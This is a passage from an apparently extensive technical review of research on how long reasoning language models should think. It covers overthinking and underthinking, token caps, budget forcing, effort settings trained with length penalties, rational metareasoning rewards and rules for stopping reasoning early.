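Caldarella and colleagues found even larger gains by stopping a model as soon as its answer was correct. Accuracy for a Qwen3 model rose from 58.3% to 91.7% on AIME 2025, and from 55.8% to 77.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Some of this gain is luck. A model that guessed at random among four options at ten stopping points would hit the right one at least once 94% of the time, and a perfect stopping rule would count that as a correct answer. But in the paper's tests of models that also read images, the models ended with a wrong answer on 24% of the free-form questions they had solved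 at some point, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones. Guessing would produce the opposite pattern, so luck is not the whole explanation, though the true gain could still be much smaller than these figures.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers at every stopping point to reduce the role of luck. They tested six open-weight models on 963 questions, with 16 chains per question and stopping points about 256 tokens apart. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy had fallen 9 points from that peak by the end of the chain. The table gives averages over the six models.

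| Questions | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Tokens after the peak | Points lost after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13% | 67% | 57% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems, mostly easier) | 69% | 95% | 79% | 1.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 37% | 63% | 61% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26% | 62% | 60% | 12.4 |

The models wasted the most thinking on MATH-500, where they lost the fewest correct answers, so waste and harm did not rise together here. Caldarella and colleagues found a similar pattern when they stopped models as soon as their answer had stayed the same for two steps. The average chain shrank from 17 steps to 5, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, so the rule reduced waste without recovering the answers that the models had been losing.

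Even with 16 answers per stopping point, luck can inflate the measured loss. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly at each of 23 stopping points, roughly the number in an average GPQA chain. Stopping early would gain nothing, but the luckiest point would still score about 82%, and the method would record a loss of 22 points. Real chains are less noisy, because a model that has written down an answer usually repeats it. But Guan and colleagues found that the measured loss fell from 11.1 points with 4 answers per stopping point to 9.0 with 16, and it would presumably fall further with more.

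They also found that stopping each chain at its own ideal point would raise accuracy from 72% to about 81%, or match the 72% with only 14% of the tokens. If all chains for a question had to share one token limit, the best accuracy would be about 76%. If the only choice for each question were between full reasoning and none, it would be about 73%. Separate stops help so much because chains differ even when the model and the question are the same. Between two such chains, the share of tokens after the peak differed by 20 percentage points on average.

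### Diminishing returns

Most late reasoning doesn't change the answer. Caldarella and colleagues compared the model's answer before and after each of about 850,000 steps. In 96% of cases, the step didn't change whether the answer was right. The answer went from wrong to right 16,965 times and from right to wrong 14,394 times, a small net gain. Guan and colleagues found that improvements outnumber losses early in a chain, but that later most steps change nothing and losses become relatively more common.

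Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured the decline in returns by imposing lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens on two models with 32 billion parameters. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the limit they inserted the end-of-thinking token. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, changed as follows:

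| Reasoning tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

The first 3,500 extra tokens added 18 points and the next 4,000 added 7. The drop at the end equals about half a problem, which is too small to show that the last 4,000 tokens did harm.

The best length depended heavily on the problem's difficulty. On MATH-500, which grades its problems from 1 to 5, accuracy was highest at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and about 7,500 for the hardest. A single limit for all problems would either waste tokens on the easy ones or cut the hard ones short.

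Zhou and colleagues also conclude that R1-32B loses more right answers than it gains beyond about 7,000 tokens, but their counts are hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens on, they list 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That would leave fewer right answers at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000, yet the accuracy they report rose by a point. They did show that models abandon correct answers. In 54 of the 80 right-to-wrong cases they read, the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it had tried a different method and made a mistake.

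*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts two explanations for why more reasoning can lower accuracy. In the first, which it attributes to Wu and colleagues, each step carries some risk of error and the errors accumulate. If every step were right 99% of the time and nothing got corrected, a chain of 100 steps would be free of errors only 37% of the time. This explanation is incomplete as it stands, because models do correct themselves, as the 16,965 changes from wrong to right show. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the problem to limited attention, meaning the network's limited capacity to draw on everything earlier in the text.

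### Harder questions draw longer reasoning

A simple plot of accuracy against length can make reasoning look harmful when it is helping, because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. Say a model uses 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% of them right, and uses 10,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. If it had stopped after 1,000 tokens on the hard questions, it might have got only 10% of them right.

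Zhou and colleagues looked at chains that R1-32B had made long without any forcing, to show that their forcing method did not cause the decline. Accuracy was 54% for chains of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47% for chains of 12,000 to 16,000. But the two groups contain different questions, and the longest chains probably came from the hardest ones, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

Imposing the length solves the problem because every question then appears at every length. But adding "Wait" after a model has finished may signal to it that its answer was wrong. Asking for a certain length in the prompt is less disruptive but also less exact. In tests by Gema and colleagues, models wrote more when asked for more, but the relationship was modest.

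The alternative is to let the length vary naturally and compare several attempts at the same question. Gema and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They then computed accuracy separately for the shortest responses, the second shortest, and so on. Each group contains every question exactly once, so the five groups are equally difficult.

This still doesn't show that length causes errors. An early mistake may instead make a chain longer, because the model keeps running into contradictions. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that, on 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that produced both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. Either explanation could account for this. Guan and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting a single chain at different points, so that the text up to each cut is the same. However,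 their method makes the model answer at points where it would not have chosen to.

### Tasks where longer reasoning lowered accuracy

Gema and colleagues designed tasks to bring out inverse scaling in test-time compute, where a model performs worse as it reasons for longer. They tested nine models from 2025 on each task, both with an imposed reasoning length and with the model left to decide how long to reason.

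The simplest task was counting. One question mentioned an apple and an orange, added a friend's riddle giving a 61% probability that they were a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange, and asked how many fruits there were. The correct answer was always 2. Each of the 2,500 questions contained one to five such distractors, and another 2,500 questions used snippets of Python code as distractors instead.

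When researchers let DeepSeek R1 reason at its natural length on problems with five mathematical distractors, it was right in 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. Accuracy did not decline this way when they imposed the length, so much of the decline may come from reasoning that grew long because the model was already confused. The Claude Opus 4 results are better evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy. Its accuracy on the mathematical version fell as reasoning grew longer, whether or not the researchers imposed the length, and on the Python version it fell from nearly 100% to about 80% with imposed length. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the mathematical version and improved on the Python version when the researchers imposed longer reasoning.

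In their reasoning text, the models first focused on the irrelevant details, then considered the simple answer, then went back to the details, which may help explain their errors. Gema and colleagues suspected that the models were also recognizing familiar puzzles, so they wrote trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes. One gives the 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Adding more distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognize.

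In the second task, which used real data, models had to predict the grades of 500 students from factors such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study correlated with the actual grades at 0.73, far more strongly than any other factor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse when made to reason for longer, but Qwen3-32B got better and several models showed no clear trend. Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely removed the problem.

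The last task was a set of 200 logic puzzles in which a solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Across the models, longer responses were less accurate when no reasoning length was imposed. In the shortest responses, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept doubting deductions they had already made. Results were more mixed when a length was imposed. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning grew. Here too, some of the decline without an imposed length may reflect reasoning that ran long because it had already gone wrong.

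The decline did not appear on four standard sets of arithmetic problems (GSM8K, ASDiv, MultiArith and GSM-IC). GSM-IC adds irrelevant sentences to its problems, so distraction alone is not enough to cause the decline. Gema and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which longer reasoning fails, so the results don't establish how common such tasks are in ordinary use. They also don't establish whether the leading models of late 2026 would fail on the tasks they found.

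### Why a coherent reasoner would not lose accuracy

Claude Opus 4's results on the counting task seem to conflict with Good's proof that free information cannot hurt, since the experiment scored only accuracy and did not penalize extra tokens. Suppose a coherent reasoner has an answer it considers 98% likely to be right. It will switch only if further thought makes another answer seem more likely, so it should expect to be at least 98% accurate after thinking.

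The failed assumption is that the reasoner will update correctly on what it learns and then choose the best act. Nothing the model writes about the apple and the orange is new evidence. The 61% was already in the question and has no bearing on the number of fruits, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it however often it came up. But a language model works from its own text as well as the question, so writing several paragraphs about probabilities can make it more likely to answer with a calculation. The model may also build on an earlier mistake as if it were part of the problem, which allows the mistake to persist.

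Choosing the best act can also fail. Caldarella and colleagues describe a model that had to say which organism in a food web would decline if the gulls disappeared. It first gave the correct answer, krill. It then reasoned that the herring population would increase, but changed its answer to herring, contradicting its own explanation.

Good's guarantee uses the reasoner's own probabilities, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself prove incoherence. A model that starts with a very high probability that any question resembling the birthday paradox needs a long calculation could reason coherently to a wrong answer. A test for coherence has to examine how the model's probabilities change.

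He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did this using the condition that Skyrms calls trusting the process, which implies that a coherent reasoner's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to have later. They recorded how likely a model seemed to think a claim was before and after reasoning, and fitted the equation

belief after − belief before = a + M × belief before + error

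For a coherent reasoner, M is 0. If M is positive, reasoning tends to raise the model's confidence more in the claims it initially favoured than in others, whatever the evidence.

He and colleagues found positive M scores across most models and settings, in forecasts of future events, arguments over contested opinions and predictions of which research papers a conference would accept. Higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions on questions with known answers. A second model measured the beliefs by rating how confident the text sounded, so they are stated beliefs. Independent errors in the initial ratings would push M below zero, so they cannot explain the positive scores.

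Clinging to a first opinion is a different fault from abandoning a right answer, and many of the models He and colleagues tested were conventional ones prompted to reason step by step. But both faults violate the assumption that ensures extra thinking won't make answers worse on average. With either fault, the expected improvement from another step can be negative, so a stopping rule has to account for that even when tokens cost nothing.

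### Stopping too soon

Experiments that cut a model's reasoning short show what it would have answered if it had stopped earlier. They can't show what it would have found by continuing, so they can only detect overthinking. This may be one reason why much more of the published evidence concerns thinking too long.

Thinking too little can reduce accuracy much more than thinking too long. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, full reasoning raised accuracy from 36% to 72%, while stopping at the ideal point would have added about 9 points more. The loss from stopping too early depends on the question. In *ThinkBrake*, making Qwen3-4B-Thinking answer without reasoning lowered its accuracy from 95.1% to 92.6% on grade-school word problems, and from 77.1% to 3.3% on AIME 2024.

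Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models on both kinds of mistake. For underthinking they used 11 types of reasoning task, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, along with competition mathematics. For overthinking they used simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Two of the models can run with or without thinking:

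| Model | Hard tasks, no thinking | Hard tasks, thinking | Simple questions, no thinking | Simple questions, thinking | Thinking tokens per simple question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 18.9% | 55.5% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.1% | 58.3% | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

The contrast is partly due to how the tasks were chosen. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a hard task only if a small thinking model beat a much larger model without thinking by more than 10 points, and a simple question only if another model answered it correctly eight times out of eight. The gap would be smaller when averaged over ordinary tasks. Still, thinking nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 4's score on the hard tasks, even though Sonnet 4 wasn't used to select them.

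These comparisons show that reasoning is valuable on hard questions, but not how often a reasoning model, left to itself, stops reasoning too early. There is less direct evidence on that point. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models reason at disproportionate length about simple problems and too little about complex ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, mention a test on radio word puzzles in which reasoning models often wrote "I give up" partway through and then answered wrongly. A model with no prospect of solving a puzzle saves tokens by giving up, so giving up counts as underthinking only if the model had a good enough chance of finding the answer.

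### Dropping one idea for another

Wang and colleagues introduced the term underthinking for models that switch between ideas too readily. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, on difficult mathematics and science questions. On average, the models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones, and switched ideas 418% more often. In one case, QwQ had a workable approach after 411 tokens, but went through 24 more ideas and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise found that premature switching is more common in wrong answers and on harder problems.

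Difficulty again complicates the comparison, because a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem will try many approaches and fail. In that case, the switching is a symptom of the difficulty. To separate this from underthinking, Wang and colleagues asked two other models whether each abandoned idea could have led to the correct answer. In more than 70% of the wrong responses, the models judged that at least one idea could have.

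That figure is less reliable than it looks. In a check on 90 ideas, the judging method wrongly approved 18% of the bad ones. If its errors are independent, a response with six bad ideas and no good ones has a 70% chance of having at least one approved. The judges also saw the correct answer, which could make an idea look more promising than it was.

Changing how often a model switches ideas is a better test. Wang and colleagues cut the odds of a model choosing words such as "alternatively" to about a twentieth of their usual value during the first 600 tokens of each new idea. On AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so some of its failures on hard mathematics did come from switching too soon. Its gains on other question sets were between 0.5 and 1.5 points. DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, had less to gain, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only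 from 73.8% to 74.8%. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea did not help.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, replaced the judges with a more direct test. They had a model continue from an idea it had dropped, while suppressing words like "wait" and "but" so that it could not change course. If the continuation reached the correct answer, they trained the model to prefer the continuation to what it had originally written. Across four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this training raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points and reduced the number of tokens by 19% to 35%. Accuracy also rose on programming problems, although the training used only mathematics.

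The shorter chains make sense if a model that follows a good idea through doesn't have to try several others. They also mean that nobody can tell from length alone which mistake a model is making. A long chain that ends in a wrong answer may contain a correct answer the model later abandoned, or a good idea it never followed through. Stopping earlier would help in the first case, but in the second the model needed to keep working on its idea.

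Switching is sometimes useful. *ThinkBrake* tested an existing method that suppresses words such as "wait" and "hmm" throughout the reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 19% fewer tokens on average, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 77.1% to 66.7%, so some of the suppressed doubts were evidently useful.

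## Budgets set in advance and brevity learned in training

A developer can limit a model's reasoning before anyone knows how hard the question is. The developer can stop the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, request a certain length in the prompt, or train the model to be briefer in general. A cap or a requested length is a single number chosen in advance, like the fixed allocations that engineers give anytime algorithms. Training is more flexible because a model can learn to write more about some questions than others.

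### Cutting the reasoning off

A hard cap can cover the whole response or only the reasoning. If it covers the whole response, the model can run out of tokens before it answers, as OpenAI warns developers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B grade-school word problems with a total cap of 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and left none for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. This can also happen with a larger cap. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), 42 of 234 responses used all 1,536 tokens they were allowed on reasoning and contained no text for the user.

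Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven small open-weight models on programming tasks with a cap of 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half the responses hit the cap before the reasoning ended. Of all the responses that ran out of tokens, 94% contained a loop, meaning a long passage in which the model repeated the same text at least three times. A higher cap would probably have given most of these models more room to repeat themselves.

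A cap that applies only to the reasoning leaves room for an answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a program that counts the reasoning tokens and, at the limit, sets the probability of every token except the end-of-thinking token to zero. The model then has to answer from whatever it has written. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compares an ordinary cut-off with a forced answer on Qwen3.5-4B at equal total lengths. At the tightest limit in one set of results, the model got 0.56% of problems right with the cut-off and 9.44% with the forced answer. The gap was smaller at a much looser limit, 65.00% against 69.44%, because most chains of reasoning ended before reaching it.

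Forcing the end-of-thinking token does not always end the reasoning. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a small model sometimes kept correcting itself in the answer until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence.

Twist and colleagues also forced models to stop reasoning at limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens. CodeReason-7B, which often ran out of tokens, scored almost 20 percentage points higher with a suitable limit than with unrestricted reasoning. OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning, while the larger Qwen models often kept improving on the hardest tasks as the limit rose. The researchers picked each model's best limit after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance should expect smaller gains.

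### Making a model continue

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which Zhou and colleagues used to impose reasoning lengths by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. In *s1*, adding "Wait" raised the model's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two problems. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) finds that most, and perhaps all, of the model's apparent improvement with length came from its low scores when its reasoning was cut short. The model's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth.

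Later tests were mostly discouraging:

- *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that forced continuation lengthened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while its accuracy fell steadily.
- In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), it made little difference to a model with 14 billion parameters and sometimes made one with 70 billion worse.
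- In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), it brought modest gains in mathematics and a loss on a science benchmark. After the first few continuations, the answer rarely changed.

*Reasoning Cache* suggests that a finished answer followed by repeated prompts to continue is unlike anything in the model's training. Forcing the model to continue also overrides its decision to stop, without any evidence that the decision was wrong, so it can help only if the model tends to stop too early.

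### Asking for a length

Requesting a reasoning length in the prompt is easier than changing the software, but models follow the request loosely. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to reason for 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and it used 433, 667 and 735 on average. Quadrupling the requested length increased the actual length by only 70%. Any differences in accuracy were within the random variation between runs.

Twist and colleagues asked their models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens. The share of responses over that limit fell from 36% to 22% for OLMo3-7B, but changed much less for most other models and rose for OpenReason-7B. Vaguer requests could do more damage. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points when the team told it to be concise or to consider only a few key aspects of the task.

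Developers can also set a limit outside the prompt, but providers differ in how they treat it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) sent several models short decision problems through a single service, with thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the models used.

| Thinking limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
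|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 always stayed under its token limit and never came close to the larger limits. The service turned each of GPT-5.1's limits into an effort level, and all three levels produced the same amount of reasoning. Nothing enforced DeepSeek-R1's limits, and it exceeded the 1,024-token one in 79% of its responses.

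These differences matter for any experiment on the effects of longer reasoning. GPT-5.1 did the same amount of thinking at limits of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, so comparing its results at those limits would not show whether longer reasoning has an effect. Kraishan avoided this mistake by analysing the tokens each model actually used.

### How developers train an effort setting

A model can follow a requested length more closely if its training rewards it for doing so. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) credits Aggarwal and Welleck with a reinforcement-learning method of this kind from 2025. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model that DeepSeek released in September, documents how the company trained its effort settings:

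1. Add a line to the prompt that gives an effort level b, from 1 to 100, and explains that higher values ask for more thorough reasoning.
2. For each training question, generate several responses at each of a few effort levels.
3. Score each response on the task and subtract a penalty for length.
4. Compare each response only with others to the same question at the same effort level, and make the better ones more likely.

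The penalty for a response with ℓ reasoning tokens is

penalty = the smaller of C and k(b) × ℓ ÷ L

k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

L is a reference length and C is the largest penalty a response can receive. The coefficient k(b) equals k₀ at the lowest effort level, b_min, and each increase of τ in the effort level divides k(b) by e (about 2.7). The fourth step ensures that a long response at high effort never competes with a short one at low effort. The model therefore learns to be brief when the prompt gives a low effort level, instead of becoming briefer at every level.

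Training used only a few levels, but the model also responds sensibly to numbers in between. The three settings DeepSeek sells, low, high and max, are 50, 75 and 100 on this scale. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Levels between 60 and 80 gave most of the accuracy of the maximum with less than half the tokens.

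A higher effort setting doesn't always improve results. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents had to train other language models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored higher at medium effort than at high. At high effort it used almost twice as many tokens and more often had to compress its earlier work to fit its context window, which the researchers suspect caused the drop. GPT-5.3 Codex scored higher at high effort, using 2.8 times as many tokens.

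### The price of a token

A length penalty lowers a model's total reward with each token it writes. In DeepSeek's formula, each token lowers the reward by k(b) ÷ L. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct answer earns 1, L is 10,000 and k(b) is 0.1. Each token then lowers the reward by 0.00001, so another 1,000 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. Dividing k(b) by ten would lower that threshold to 0.1 percentage points.

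An appendix to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* derives the best length from this price. Let p(ℓ) be the chance of solving a question after ℓ reasoning tokens, and p′(ℓ) the increase in that chance from one more token. The best length is where

p′(ℓ) = k(b) ÷ L

This is the value-of-computation rule applied to averages, since the model should stop when the next token gains no more than it costs. If p′(ℓ) shrinks exponentially, as a × e^(−ℓ/s), solving for ℓ gives

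ℓ = s × ln(a × L ÷ k₀) + (s ÷ τ) × (b − b_min)

Each extra point of effort then adds s ÷ τ tokens. A large s means returns diminish slowly, so the same increase in effort adds more tokens of reasoning on questions that benefit from long reasoning. DeepSeek presents this as a simplified motivation and doesn't claim that measured lengths follow it exactly.

The formula holds only until the penalty reaches C. After that, more tokens don't increase the penalty, so it no longer discourages the model from making its longest responses longer.

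### Rational metareasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built a training reward directly from Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question x, a chain of reasoning z and the correct answer y, it is

reward = ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer without any reasoning, and P(y | x, z) is the probability after it writes the chain z. The first two terms measure how much the chain helped, and γ is the penalty per token, which the researchers set at 0.1. Both probabilities come from the model itself, so the method needs no separate model to grade the reasoning.

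They trained two conventional language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, in a loop:

1. The model writes four chains for each question. In the first round, the prompt includes worked examples to show it how.
2. A program calculates each chain's reward and subtracts the average for that question.
3. The program keeps the chains with above-average rewards. It can also discard any that lead to a wrong answer.
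4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the chains they kept, and use it to write the chains for the next round.

They ran five rounds, expanding the training set from 1,024 questions to 4,096. The questions covered grade-school science, common sense, grade-school mathematics and logic.

Here is an invented example of the second and third steps, for a question where the model gives the correct answer a probability of 25% without reasoning:

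| Chain | Tokens | Probability after the chain | Gain in log-probability | Cost | Reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90% | 1.28 | 4 | −2.72 | +2.75 |
| B | 60 | 99% | 1.38 | 6 | −4.62 | +0.85 |
| C | 100 | 99% | 1.38 | 10 | −8.62 | −3.15 |
| D | 50 | 10% | −0.92 | 5 | −5.92 | −0.45 |

The program keeps A and B. C is just as convincing as B but takes 40 more tokens. D makes the correct answer less likely, yet it scores better than C because it is shorter.

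The main comparison was with STaR, an older method that uses a similar loop but keeps chains that reach the correct answer, whatever their length. The table shows averages over the four kinds of question, and the researchers rescaled the accuracy figures.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
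| Llama-3.1-8B | No reasoning | 45.8% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rational metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The token savings are clear, at 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger. The accuracy gains are less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Because STaR has no length penalty, the experiment also can't show whether the log-probability term does better than a plain reward for correctness with the same penalty per token.

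De Sabbata and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to save tokens mainly on easy questions, defined as those the original model answered correctly without reasoning. After training, the smaller model used 72 tokens on easy questions and 145 on hard ones, a wider gap than with STaR. The larger model used 89 and 139, about 31% fewer than with STaR in both cases, so it had become briefer but not more selective. On a broad knowledge test that was not part of the training, the larger model scored 36.4% against STaR's 40.2%, although these intervals overlap too.

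The reward departs from the theory in several ways, one of which is that it requires the correct answer. A model doesn't have that answer when it decides whether to stop, so the reward can only guide training. Averaging over many training questions partly makes up for this, because the model learns roughly how much reasoning tends to help on questions of a certain kind.

The reward also applies to whole chains, while the value of computation applies to single steps. If a chain settles the answer in 50 tokens and then spends 100 on pointless checks, all 150 tokens get the same low reward, which doesn't indicate where the model should have stopped. The model can learn this only if another sampled chain happens to stop sooner.

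A third difference is that, under the theory, a step has value only if it might change the decision, while this reward also rises when the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. A chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 99% earns 0.5, even though the model would have chosen that answer anyway.

Finally, the loop never compares a chain with answering without reasoning. At 0.1 per token, a chain of 146 tokens incurs a penalty of 14.6, which it could offset only if the correct answer's probability before reasoning was below about one in two million. A model that maximized this reward would skip almost all reasoning. Every reward in the invented example is negative, but the program still keeps two chains because their rewards are higher than the others.

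### One number for easy and hard questions

A fixed budget gives every question the same number of tokens. Suppose a model with unlimited reasoning would have a 90% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, but its chance approaches that limit ten times as slowly on the hard question as on the easy one. In the notation above, p(ℓ) = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−ℓ/s)), with s equal to 500 for the easy question and 5,000 for the hard one. The table compares a penalty of 0.00001 per token with a fixed length that uses the same total number of tokens.

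| Method | Easy question | Hard question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | 2,600 tokens, 89.5% | 14,450 tokens, 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Fixed length | 8,525 tokens, 90.0% | 8,525 tokens, 73.6% | 81.8% |

At the fixed length, the model uses almost 6,000 extra tokens on the easy question to gain half a point, and it loses 11 points on the hard one. This comparison exaggerates the problem with a cap, since a model can stop before reaching it.

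DeepSeek's results show how much the ideal length can vary. At maximum effort, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 11,400 tokens per response on AIME 2026 and 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a much harder set of problems. A cap of 20,000 tokens would have been ample for the average AIME response but cut most of the reasoning from the average Apex one.

The best cap also differs between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines six models that averaged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens without a cap. Accuracy fell as the caps tightened, and models that used fewer tokens when uncapped tended to lose less accuracy.

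*Budget Internalization* finds that training a model to a fixed budget improves its accuracy within that budget but reduces how much it gains from additional reasoning.

The case for fixed budgets is that they are predictable, simple to run and easy to audit. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, a cap of 8,000 reasoning tokens limits the cost of reasoning to 32 cents. Enforcing the cap takes only a counter, and an auditor can confirm from the usage records that it worked. By contrast, checking that a model has learned to stop at the right time requires a test for every kind of question it might receive. Verma therefore recommends a hard cap to anyone who needs a firm limit on reasoning.

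These are good reasons to have a cap, but they do not require a tight one. A cap well above the model's usual length would rarely interrupt useful reasoning and would still end the loops that Twist and colleagues found.

### Letting the model choose

Many 2026 models adjust the length of their reasoning to the question, within limits that the user or provider sets. An effort setting, for example, changes how sparingly the model uses tokens but lets it decide how long to reason. Anthropic's adaptive thinking also lets the model skip reasoning altogether.

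A developer can also ask the model to choose its own effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) gives a prompt that shows the model a task and a list of levels from low to max. The prompt explains that longer thinking takes more time and money, and asks for the lowest level that will still solve the task. The model has to reply before attempting the task, so it must judge the difficulty from the question alone. That judgment can be wrong, as with the trivial questions by Gema and colleagues that looked like famous paradoxes.

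The AutoThink models in *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) try an answer before reasoning. They choose between listed options, such as approving or denying a request. If a model gives one option a probability of at least 90%, it answers immediately. Otherwise it reasons for up to 4,096 tokens and combines its new probabilities with the old ones, giving the new ones three times the weight.

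The training reward closely resembles that of De Sabbata and colleagues. It measures how much the reasoning improved the model's probabilities, using a score that favours honest confidence, and subtracts a penalty for overlong reasoning. A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities before and after the reasoning, so the model being trained cannot raise its reward by changing how it processes its own reasoning. This training shortened the reasoning by up to 65% and largely preserved accuracy.

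On 7,800 computer-generated decisions, the largest AutoThink model answered 39% without reasoning and got 96% of those right. On the rest, reasoning raised its accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 wrong answers and making 94 right ones wrong. Zhuang and colleagues designed the test themselves around decisions that need computation, so reasoning may help less on other kinds of decisions. The model was confident in the 4% of immediate answers it got wrong, so a rule based on its confidence would not trigger reasoning for them.

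## Rules that watch the reasoning and decide when to end it

A stopping rule tracks some sign of progress while the model reasons, and ends the reasoning when that sign reaches a certain level. It can therefore respond to what the model finds along the way, unlike a token limit or an effort level, which a developer sets before the reasoning starts. This makes it a monitor in the sense used for anytime algorithms.

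### The common loop

Most stopping rules repeat the same steps:

1. Let the model reason until the next checkpoint, such as the end of a paragraph or another 250 tokens.
2. Read a signal.
3. Compare the signal with a threshold.
4. If the signal has passed the threshold, insert the end-of-thinking token and let the model answer. Otherwise, let the model continue.

Many rules use a trial answer to decide when to stop. A program copies the reasoning so far, adds the end-of-thinking token to the copy, and has the model write a short answer. The original reasoning then continues without the trial answer in it.

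Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 100 − 33 − 20 + 6 = 53. A model that forgets to add back the 6 gets 47. Left alone, the model would reason for 1,500 tokens. Its trial answers might look like this:

| Tokens so far | Trial answer | Model's confidence in it |
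|---|---|---|
| 200 | 47 | 62% |
| 400 | 47 | 84% |
| 600 | 53 | 71% |
| 800 | 53 | 93% |
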